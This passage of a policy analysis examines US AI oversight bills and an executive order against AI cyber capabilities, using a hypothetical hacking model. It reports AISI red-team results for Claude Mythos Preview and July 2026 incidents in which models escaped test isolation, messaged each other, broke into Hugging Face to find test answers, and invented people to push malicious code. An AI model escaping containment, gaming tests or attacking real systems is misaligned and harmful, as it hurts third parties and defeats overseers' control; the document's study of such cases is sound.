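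The department would run a programme of "standardized and classified testing", whereas the 2024 bill would have had developers test their own models. The programme's methods would have to match or exceed the jailbreaks expected in the real world, and its red teams would need expertise "comparable to sophisticated malicious actors". Where feasible, the programme would also arrange classified third-party assessments and blind evaluations. A red team testing Locksmith might pose as customers and try to obtain a program for breaking into an email server, then check whether Locksmith stayed within its instructions on harmless tasks.

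Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes these as tests against "jailbreak and exploit techniques", but the bill mentions only jailbreaking. It does not direct testers to measure how well a model finds or exploits software flaws. The department could do so under the clauses on weaponization and critical infrastructure, and probably would.

After testing, the programme would give the developer a formal report on the risks and safety measures the testers had identified. The programme would also recommend ways to contain or reduce those risks, but the developer could ignore the recommendations.

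The bill bans deployment only by someone who hasn't participated in the testing or hasn't supplied the requested information. It contains no safety criteria and no approval step, though several press accounts implied that models had to pass the tests. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a developer couldn't deploy a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) referred to "testing and approval before deployment".

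Suppose the red team gets Locksmith to break into 90 of 100 practice servers, and the department's report calls it the most dangerous model tested so far. If the developer has done everything the department asked, it can still publish the weights immediately. Under the 2024 bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce could have prohibited the release.

The department might still be able to delay a model, because the bill doesn't define "participate". If participation means only joining the programme and supplying materials, the developer could release Locksmith while the tests were running. If it means waiting for the tests to finish, the department could keep Locksmith off the market for as long as they took, since the bill sets no deadline for finishing them. The department could also keep asking for more information. A developer might sue over an unreasonable delay, but getting a model released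 that way would be slow.

The fine is "not less than $1,000,000 per day", the amount the 2024 bill set as a maximum. A firm with six employees that substantially modifies a published frontier model also counts as a developer, and would owe at least $10 million if it released its version ten days before joining the programme. Biometric Update expected the amount to deter even the largest companies from treating fines as a cost of business, but small firms probably have the most to fear. The bill doesn't specify who would impose the fine or how a developer could contest it, and it includes no prison term.

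### Before training and after release

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed the bill but faulted it for requiring no disclosure before training or before a company used a model internally. The bill does give the department some power to obtain information at these stages, because its definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" and the duty to supply information doesn't depend on deployment. The Secretary could therefore ask Locksmith's developer for its training plans, but officials might not know that training was about to happen, because the bill requires no advance notice.

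A company that meant to use Locksmith only in-house could argue that the bill doesn't apply to it, because the definition of a developer refers to systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". MIRI's objection is serious for cyber risk, since an in-house model that can break into computers is already connected to the company's own network.

The bill also doesn't require anyone to report an incident, though it defines "adverse AI incident" at length. If Locksmith's developer learned that a gang had used the model to lock a hospital's records, it could keep the news to itself. The letter from Hassan and Ernst shows the effect in practice, since one of their questions was when Anthropic had told the national cyber director, or an agency that works with the office, about the September 2025 operation.

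The Secretary could try to fill the gap by requesting records of misuse. The bill's list of materials isn't exhaustive, and the duty to answer requests continues after a model's release. But officials would have to know to ask, whereas a reporting duty would require developers to disclose attacks that officials had never heard of. Monthly requests to every developer would come close to a reporting system, though a developer might object that Congress hadn't created one.

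According to Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford University has argued that testing before release is "not enough" and should come with adverse-event reporting. The outlet thought the department's annual updates to Congress would partly fill this gap. The updates might help legislators see trends, but they would be too slow to warn hospitals about a flaw that criminals were already exploiting.

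### A plan for permanent oversight

The tests are meant to prepare for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight, then update it at least once a year.

The plan "shall" recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and structures for regulatory oversight. The Secretary would therefore have to include licensing, although MIRI describes it as something the plan "can include". But the bill ties the recommendations to evidence from the tests, so a Secretary who found little danger could propose minimal licensing requirements. The recommendations wouldn't bind any developer, and Congress could ignore them.

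The plan must also cover continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and propose any new agency or extra funding that permanent oversight might need. The bill lists five things to look for in the test results: the potential for weaponization, self-replication, scheming, autonomous decision-making and the ability to automate AI development. Self-replication is the closest of these to a specific hacking skill, because a model must break into a computer it has no permission to use before it can copy itself there.

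This part of the bill does not tie "weaponization potential" to any particular kind of adversary. The Secretary could report that Locksmith would greatly help ordinary ransomware gangs, even if an attack by one doesn't meet the definition of an adverse AI incident.

The bill's schedule is tight. If it had become law on the day it was introduced, the department would have had until 28 December 2025 to start the programme and until 24 September 2026 to deliver the plan. That would have left about nine months to test models, draw general lessons from the results and design a licensing system, so the first plan would probably be based on tests of very few models.

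The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the duty to participate would then have no effect. If Congress hadn't acted on any of the plans by then, the country would again have no compulsory tests.

The compute threshold is harder to change than the seven-year limit suggests. The Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced AI system at any time, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution became law, which requires passage by both houses and normally the president's signature. The bill provides no fast procedure in the Senate, so a contested change would need 60 votes there, like an ordinary bill. The mechanism therefore gives the Secretary little more than the power to propose a change, although Biometric Update described it as a way to keep the threshold calibrated to reality.

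Instead of proposing another compute threshold, the Secretary could define covered models as those that score above a certain level on a set of hacking tasks. This would include a small specialist model that the current threshold misses. The plan must also address improvements in algorithmic efficiency, the main reason a fixed threshold goes out of date. Until Congress voted, testers could study that problem only in models above the current threshold, unless a smaller developer volunteered.

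### Why the Department of Energy

The four senators behind the 2024 framework had already praised the department for its national laboratories, computers and experience with nuclear secrets. In December 2023 the laboratories had more than 70,000 scientists, engineers, researchers and support staff, according to testimony published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2023). Rev's *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness* records Senator Joe Manchin tracing the department's involvement with AI to the 1960s. Manchin also warned that careless access to AI could let attackers create "a weapon, disease, or cyber attack" with much less expertise.

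An earlier Senate bill on AI at the Department of Energy included testbeds, which are controlled settings for trying out technology. In a passage later struck out, the bill's text counted models with more than a trillion parameters as frontier AI, a threshold based on model size instead of training compute.

The department's experience of testing frontier models was strongest in nuclear matters. A 2024 national security memorandum put it in charge of testing them for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*. On chemical, biological and other threats, it was to coordinate assessments across the government. In November 2024 the department and ten of its laboratories joined a task force on national security testing that covered cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, but the Commerce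 Department's AI Safety Institute chaired it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) also lists the National Security Agency and CISA as members, so cyber expertise was spread across several agencies.

The department's own cyber work concentrates on the power system. In April 2026 its cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched Mjölnir, a testbed for AI models that help run the energy sector. Users upload a model, attack it and measure how often it behaves unsafely or reveals private data, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). These tests treat the model as the target of an attack, which is closer to the concern with model security than to the concern with cyber misuse.

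A second testbed, Stormbreaker, followed in July 2026 and is much closer to what the bill would need. It tests language models and AI agents in power systems and on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as turbines and valves. Users can change one part of the set-up at a time, such as the model's instructions or tools, and measure the effect, or make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) says infrastructure operators can use Stormbreaker to judge how well AI supports defence and attack.

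Testers might start Locksmith on a simulated substation that has an old, well-known flaw. They could then repair the flaw, divide the network into separate parts and add an alarm, noting when Locksmith stopped getting through. Next they could give it better hacking tools and start again. They would learn far more about the danger to a real grid than they would from a single score on a fixed list of puzzles.

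That expertise fits the bill's clause on critical infrastructure very well, but it is less relevant to the furniture maker's order records, because ransomware usually attacks ordinary office computers. The department could borrow specialists from CISA or the National Security Agency, but the bill doesn't require either agency to help.

### A regulator in all but name

Patrick Coyle, who writes about chemical plant security, raised several objections soon after the bill was introduced. Coyle (2025), in *Review*, acknowledged that the bill doesn't give the department formal regulatory power over AI, but argued that compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounts to regulation in practice. Coyle expected this to develop into active regulation because nothing in the bill forbids it.

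Dean Ball, by then at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", Reason reported. The text doesn't give the department a veto over a model that tests badly. The department would have something closer to a veto if it could delay a release by leaving its tests unfinished or repeatedly asking for more information. A deadline for the tests and a definition of participation would remove most of that problem.

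Reason also objected that compliance would take time and money that developers could otherwise use to help keep the United States ahead in AI. MIRI agreed that the bill would impose costs but saw this as a strength, because it would set a precedent for imposing costs on AI development when necessary. The two disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

A clause that attracted particular suspicion would require the programme to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", if such a system seemed likely to arise. Reason called the clause ominous, while MIRI took it as evidence that the sponsors were serious. The bill doesn't authorise nationalisation, and Congress would need to pass another law before the department could act on such a proposal.

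### No new money and another copy of the weights

The bill provides no new funding, as Coyle pointed out. The department's computers and staff would give it a better start than a new agency, but they are already committed to other work. Red teams that can match sophisticated attackers are expensive, and staff can't protect the grid while they are using Locksmith to break into practice servers. The Secretary could ask for more money in the plan for permanent oversight, but that plan might arrive nine months after the tests had to begin.

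The effect of a funding shortage would depend on what "participate" means. A poorly funded programme would delay releases if developers have to wait for the tests to finish, and would otherwise produce superficial tests and reassuring reports.

Coyle was also concerned that the bill doesn't limit how the department may share what it collects, either on its own initiative or in response to requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act already exempts trade secrets and classified information, which partly answers this objection and makes it unlikely that a journalist could obtain Locksmith's weights through such a request. Sharing inside the government is a more realistic concern. An intelligence agency might want a copy of Locksmith for its own operations, and the bill doesn't specify whether the department could provide one.

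The weights would also be valuable to foreign spies. If the department kept copies of every American frontier model, a thief who got into one government network could take all of them, along with the training data and the reports on how to get past each model's safeguards. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* argues that closer ties between AI companies and the laboratories raise the stakes of theft by hacking. It adds that these ties might deter some adversaries but could make an attack more likely to escalate into a wider conflict.

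A copy of the weights at the laboratories would give thieves a second target, because the developer would keep its own copy. That is true even if the laboratories are more secure than some AI companies, as supporters can argue they may well be after guarding nuclear secrets for decades. Supporters have a better reply, which is that the bill allows the Secretary to request weights but doesn't require it. Testers could examine Locksmith on the developer's own servers, or bring the weights to an isolated machine and delete them afterwards. Either method would be somewhat less convenient for the department, but the bill could have required one of them in a single sentence.

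Reason described the bill as unlikely to pass as written. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action after the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

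## April to September 2026: AI hacking and what the earlier bills would have done

The 2025 bill had been in committee for six months when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It was a real model that resembled Locksmith, and Anthropic declined to put it on general sale, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The senators had worried since 2024 about this kind of model, which could help people carry out cyberattacks. In July, models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a test and into another company's systems, although nobody had told them to. The two 2024 proposals barely address such autonomous hacking.

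### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February. The company had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, which it had never done before, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The model later found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

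Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

AISI, the British government's testing institute, examined an early version before the release. In short exercises, the model had to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at the hardest level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus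 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

The simulated network was an easy target in some ways, because it had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concludes that the model could attack small, poorly protected networks once it had access to them, but leaves open whether it could beat good defences.

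Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June, treating finding flaws and writing programs that exploit them as separate skills. For writing exploits, it combined about fifteen tests into an index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities disclosed at 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but the partners were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw.

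### Mythos Preview under the 2024 bill

Suppose the 2024 bill had become law and the new office had its test ready by the start of 2026. The bill would cover Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The number of operations isn't public, so the rest of this example assumes it was above that threshold.

Anthropic's duties would have begun before the public had heard of the model. The Senate bill counts any access outside the developer's custody as deployment, and many partners had already used the model for several weeks by 7 April. Anthropic would therefore have had to run the test and notify the office by about mid-March. Read literally, the bill would also count giving AISI access as deployment, so a developer would have to finish the government's test before asking an outside tester for help. The office would surely want to avoid that, perhaps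 by treating testers as part of the developer's custody.

The next step is to measure uplift over the baseline, which is what a person could do without any covered frontier model. The published results mostly don't measure this. On the simulated network, Mythos Preview was 6 steps ahead of Opus 4.6 (22 versus 16), but Opus 4.6 doesn't belong in the baseline if training it also took more than 10^26 operations. The office would need results for people using ordinary hacking tools and smaller AI models, and none of these evaluations includes them.

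The answer would also depend heavily on the person. An expert can take over AISI's network unaided in about 20 hours, so the model would mostly save an expert time. A beginner probably couldn't do it at all, but one who could run Mythos Preview as well as AISI's testers did would have about a 30% chance of a full takeover. That is a large uplift for the sort of attacker the senators worried about, someone without expertise who gains dangerous skills from AI.

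The published results differ in how much they would help the office establish uplift.

| Task | Mythos Preview | Comparison | Evidence of uplift over the bill's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over a simulated network | 3 of 10 attempts | No other model had finished | Strong for beginners, weaker for experts |
| Hardest short hacking exercises | 73% | No model could do any before April 2025 | Probable, but depends on how smaller models score |
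| Reproducing known flaws from a description | 83% | Opus 4.6: 67% | Weak, because the comparison may be with another covered model |
| Exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser | Reliable | Opus 4.6: twice in several hundred attempts | Strong, although the test left out some of the browser's protections |
| Finding new flaws | Thousands | Small open models could recognise several of them | Unclear |

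The last row matters because small open models probably belong in the baseline. According to Epoch AI, a start-up called AISLE reported that some of these models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw in a preselected passage of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, so this doesn't prove that the uplift was zero. But an official who wanted to ban Mythos Preview would have a much better case if it were based on writing exploits rather than finding flaws.

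The baseline would also have risen during the year. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, would probably have raised the summer baseline close to the generation of Opus 4.6. Six steps might then be a fair estimate of the uplift in June, but it was probably larger in March.

#### What the rubric would have to decide

The rubric would need to turn a result such as 3 in 10 into a judgement. Three successes in ten may sound like a model that usually fails, but an attacker can try again somewhere else. If a gang attacked five networks as weak as AISI's, and each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of taking over at least one would be:

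1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83, or 83%

A rubric that scored only single attempts would therefore understate the danger from ransomware gangs, which rarely care which company they hit. The score would also depend on the testing budget, because the model's performance was still improving when AISI reached its limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

Safeguards are a harder problem. Anthropic used software to detect three kinds of request, ranging from computer worms, which hardly anyone needs for honest work, to routine searches for vulnerabilities. The company chose not to block any of these for its partners, because defenders need to write exploits to check that a flaw is real, and relied on vetting and monitoring instead.

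Under the bill, a model would be judged on whether it "has incorporated sufficient safeguards" against dangerous outputs. On a literal reading, the version for partners would do badly, because it was meant to produce such outputs for them. A public version that refused most hacking requests could do better, even though millions of strangers could look for ways around the refusals.

A sensible Under Secretary could avoid this result by relying on another clause, which covers whether the developer has "sufficiently mitigated" the risk. Vetting customers is a form of mitigation. On that reading, the restricted release would probably have passed, and the office would have had good grounds to prohibit a general release without strong safeguards. But the bill had dropped the framework's licence for vetted customers, which matched Anthropic's arrangement almost exactly. In October the company divided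 its access programme for security professionals into three tiers, making it similar to the system the senators had abandoned.

#### Whether 90 days would have sufficed

Ninety days would have been plenty of time to run the tests. AISI finished its first set before the release, and most of the work was letting the model make repeated attempts.

If the regulations had required developers to hold models back during the review, the delay could have done harm. Even if the office had accepted Anthropic's notice on 24 February, the day staff first used the model, the review could have run until 24 May, 47 days after the announcement. During those 47 days, the partners would have been unable to use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. The office could have finished early, and probably should have for a release limited to defenders, but the bill gives it no incentive to do so.

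Choosing which version to test would have been harder. AISI's first published results came from an early version, but according to Epoch AI, partners received a later and much stronger one in April. A newer version that AISI tested took over the simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It also solved a second simulation, which involves industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The early version had never solved that one.

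Ten attempts per version is a small sample. If two equally good versions made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, chance would split those successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The results from the second simulation make real improvement more likely, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) treats the change as a notable jump. But evaluators using a rubric that allowed only ten attempts could easily mistake luck for progress, or progress for luck.

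The bill doesn't specify whether a late change requires a new test, but the office could require developers to test the exact version they meant to release. That would prevent the most obvious error, but AI capabilities elsewhere would keep changing during the review. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview was improving even faster. At the estimated rate, that length would grow by a factor of 2^(3/4.7) ≈ 1.56 over three months, so a result could be well out of date by the time the office acted on it.

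### A voluntary review by executive order

The Trump administration chose a voluntary approach instead. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the president backed away from an expected order in May because of concerns about regulation. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days to design a classified way of measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and a framework under which developers could volunteer their models for review.

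A participating developer could ask the government whether its model was capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

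Under this process, the government would have had access to Mythos Preview in February or early March, before the partners did. Officials could have tested the model and suggested adding a water company, for example, to the list of partners, but they couldn't have stopped the release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence, permit or advance clearance for AI models.

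The order avoids two problems in the 2024 bill. It defines covered models by what they can do, so a small specialist hacking model could qualify even if it took little computing power to train. It also treats early access for defenders as a benefit to arrange, whereas the bill's rubric covers only dangerous outputs. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, and tells CISA to help groups such as rural hospitals obtain defensive tools.

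The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that, because the threshold is secret, the government could widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. Secrecy makes some sense, since a published hacking test would show attackers which skills officials consider most dangerous. It is also easier to accept in a voluntary scheme than in one that can ban a product. But outsiders would struggle to tell whether a model went unreviewed because it was harmless or because its developer never volunteered it.

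The order measures only cyber ability, whereas the 2024 bill also covered four other dangers. It also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That approach suits ransomware gangs better than models that break in by themselves, as several did the next month.

### The incidents of July 2026

OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on machines meant to have no general internet access. The models found ways around the isolation and exchanged unauthorised messages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had run them without some of the safeguards that its public products have.

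OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. A week later it said the unreleased model, which turned out to have driven most of the attack, was a research prototype it had never intended to sell.

An internal team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who responded to an outage in early July didn't recognise these as warning signs. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, called the incident a "warning shot". The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent report the same day, though OpenAI had still left some matters undisclosed, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish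 reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another during the incident. Some copies of the model identified the attack as wrong and refused to join in, while others raised the same doubt but continued after another copy told them to.

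The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside tester's set-up gave them access. One model kept attacking after it recognised that a target was real, while a newer one stopped. Neither of the two organisations that the company had reached had noticed a break-in, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that the same tester had found an attack by an OpenAI model on a real website.

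AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, when it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented people to support its request. A human volunteer rejected the request. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no resulting harm, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

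AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so they hadn't escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse and hadn't explicitly told the models to leave real people alone. Some critics argued that a model which hacks during a hacking test is hardly "rogue". Bruce Schneier, a security specialist at Harvard, thought it fair to say that the models had exceeded their authorised scope (Schneier on Security, *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The published instructions support Schneier, since they named the simulated networks the models could attack. The critics are right that an instruction to hack makes this behaviour more likely, so the rate in these tests is a poor guide to how often a model would hack while doing ordinary office work.

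On 28 September AISI reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.

### The OpenAI incident under the earlier texts

Suppose each of the Senate's earlier proposals had been law in July 2026, and that both of OpenAI's models exceeded 10^26 operations.

| | Covered? | Tested for? | Prevented? | Reported? |
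|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2024 framework** | Only by the rules on development | No | Unlikely | No duty |
| **2024 bill** | Doubtful for the research model | Only if the red-teaming standards included it | Only if the standards required isolation and monitoring | No duty |
| **2025 bill** | The event, yes; the research model, doubtful | Yes, for any model in the programme | Unlikely | No duty |

The 2024 framework would have required OpenAI to give notice before training the research model and to build in safeguards against the four extreme risks. But those risks concerned weapons and the people who might use them, and no such person was involved in the incident. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) had pointed out this gap.

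The 2024 bill covers only models that American users can access. A court would be less willing to overlook that condition for a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release than for a product awaiting launch. GPT-5.6 Sol is a simpler case because OpenAI had already released it, but it played a smaller part.

If the bill did cover the prototype, it would have come closest of the three to preventing the attack. Its standards for the development period could have required OpenAI to isolate its test machines properly and monitor the models. OpenAI later found that the monitoring software it already used on much of its other work, but not on these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. A rule requiring monitoring of every high-risk test might well have stopped the attack, but the Under Secretary would have had to anticipate the need for it.

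The 2025 bill describes the event better than either earlier text. The models went beyond their intended scope, so the break-in was a loss of control and therefore an adverse AI incident. Testers at the Department of Energy would have had to measure how likely such incidents were in any model that entered the programme. OpenAI could have argued that the prototype was exempt, because the bill covers only systems meant for commerce.

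The testers would also have needed the right version of the model and the right tasks. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, so a test of the public version might have found almost nothing. Testers would have learned more by removing those protections, setting some tasks with no honest solution, and checking whether the model gave up.

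Even a bad result would not have allowed the department to stop OpenAI from using the prototype internally, because the bans in both bills cover only deployment. OpenAI held these models itself and had no plans to sell the one that did most of the damage.

The AISI incident shows a similar gap for models already released. A government review would have judged GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters on, but AISI then switched them off for its own test. The two bills also rely on dangerous tests without requiring anyone to contain them. Under the 2025 bill, government red teams would try to defeat the models' safeguards, possibly on computers at laboratories that hold nuclear secrets. The department would presumably isolate those computers with great care, but OpenAI had also believed that its test machines were isolated, and AISI, a government body with specialist staff, hadn't foreseen that the models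 it was testing would target real people.

None of the three texts would have required OpenAI to report the incident. The company disclosed it two days after its alarm, faster than many laws would demand. The longer delay was the 54 days between the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May and the alarm. A reporting duty does little good until someone at the company recognises that an incident has occurred. Anthropic's earliest incident also went unnoticed, from April until late July. The bills that senators wrote after these events include reporting duties, but a company would also need a reason to search its records.

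### Restraint without a statute

Opponents of a new law can point to the same events. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview although neither the law nor its own safety policy required it to. Defenders got the model first and used it to repair flaws in software that billions of people rely on. After the July incident, OpenAI locked away the prototype, paused part of its training work and invited outsiders to investigate. Its disclosure led Anthropic to look for incidents of its own, and AISI published a frank account of its own mistakes within days. A new federal office with 50 specialists might not have acted as quickly, and a compulsory waiting period could have delayed the software repairs.

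Some sceptics also doubt that Mythos Preview needed such caution. According to Epoch AI, they pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several hacking tests and that its launch caused no cyber catastrophe. The scores were similar partly because some comparisons used the weaker early version of Mythos Preview and other tests were too easy to separate the two models. Epoch AI found that the version released to partners was much better at writing exploits. It expected that wide access would have forced software makers to fix flaws much faster to avoid a rise in successful attacks.

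The case for voluntary restriction is strongest for cyber misuse. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, which is about all any restriction can do while rival and open-weight models keep improving. But VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group of unauthorised users reached the model through a contractor's systems on the day of the announcement. A law would not necessarily have kept them out, although security standards that covered contractors might have helped.

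Voluntary restraint works only if every company makes the same choice. If Anthropic had been short of money in April, or if a less cautious rival had trained the model first, nobody in Washington would have had clear authority to delay a general release. The record on autonomous hacking is also much less reassuring. OpenAI failed for weeks to understand its own warning signs, and Anthropic found its incidents only because it went looking after a competitor was publicly embarrassed.

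Anthropic considered voluntary action insufficient. In June, two months after restricting Mythos Preview and before any of these incidents became public, Anthropic (2026) called on governments to make developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and disclose incidents. Large companies can afford such duties more easily than small ones, so the proposal partly serves Anthropic's own interests. But it would also have required Anthropic to disclose break-ins like the one its model had carried out in April, which the company didn't yet know about.

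## July to October 2026: Senate bills on advance access, incident reports and liability for hacking

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. The bill would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before their release. By 1 October, senators had introduced two more bills, one requiring developers to report hacks and the other making developers liable for them.

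S. 5061 was part of a larger package. Warner formally introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). That bill is different from the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed ten weeks later.

### Which models S. 5061 covers

S. 5061 covers any model, or any system of several models, that performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The bill has no compute threshold, so it would cover Locksmith, the imaginary hacking model, however little computing power its training took.

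The bill also covers a model that "could be modified" to reach that level, so a developer couldn't avoid the rules by training Locksmith to refuse. Anyone with the weights could undo the refusals. But the phrase is very broad, because somebody could retrain almost any capable open-weight model on a collection of exploits.

An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would work out how to test whether a model has the abilities that bring it under the law. NIST, the Commerce and Treasury departments, CISA and the NSA would each choose at least one member. The Secretary of Commerce would add outside experts, including some with ties to AI developers. The experts with those ties know the models best, but they would also help decide whether their employers' products fall under the law. Members would have to sit out votes from which their employer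 would "directly and materially benefit". It's debatable whether that rule would apply to a vote on a hacking test that affects every developer.

The board would have to meet within 120 days of enactment, but the bill sets no deadline for the tests. It also sets no start date for the developers' duties, so they would presumably apply immediately. For the first few months, Locksmith's developer would have to judge for itself whether the model was covered.

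S. 5061 also drops the 2024 bill's comparison with a baseline, so it could cover a model that only matched free hacking tools. As cheap models improve, the law would cover more of them unless the board kept raising its standard. Because the bill doesn't define "provider", someone who fine-tuned a published model for hacking and posted the result online might have the same duties as OpenAI.

### Twenty-one days with the NSA

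To release Locksmith on 1 October, its developer would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to the model by 10 September, including the weights and the software needed to run them. The developer would also have to enter the model in a public registry at NIST before release.

The bill would not require the NSA to test the model or give anyone the power to delay its release. If the agency found on day 20 that Locksmith could break into most American water companies, the developer could still release it on day 21. The NSA could only offer guidance for "voluntary vendor actions".

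The bill describes cyber misuse most clearly in the passage on that guidance, which mentions foreign actors who use a model for "computer network exploitation campaigns" against the systems of critical infrastructure operators. The description doesn't cover American attackers or targets outside critical infrastructure, though nothing would stop the NSA from passing on what it had learned about such attacks.

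The more useful provision is probably the test-bed, a secure facility at the NSA. Operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that write software for them, could use a new model to test their own systems before its public release. A company that makes hospital records software could spend the three weeks running Locksmith on its own code and fixing the flaws it found. Anthropic chose to give defenders a similar head start with Claude Mythos Preview, and S. 5061 would make some version of this routine.

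Three weeks is a short time, however, for the software company to write a patch that breaks nothing else and for hundreds of hospitals to install it, even if Locksmith finds the flaw in an afternoon. The bill also sets no deadline for opening the test-bed and authorises no new money for it. It directs the NSA to use resources provided under Executive Order 14110 as far as practicable, although Trump had revoked that order eighteen months earlier.

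### A small fine with a way out

A developer that failed to give access would owe at least $100,000 a day, a tenth of the minimum in the 2025 bill. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $100,000 about every five minutes. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose a much larger penalty.

The bill's text imposes the fine only for breaching the duty to give the NSA access. PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a summary on a bill-tracking site, says the fine also applies to developers that fail to register.

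Before taking action, the Attorney General would have to warn the developer and allow seven days to fix the violation. To fix it, the developer would have to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. A company could therefore sell Locksmith until the warning arrived, do both within the week and perhaps owe nothing.

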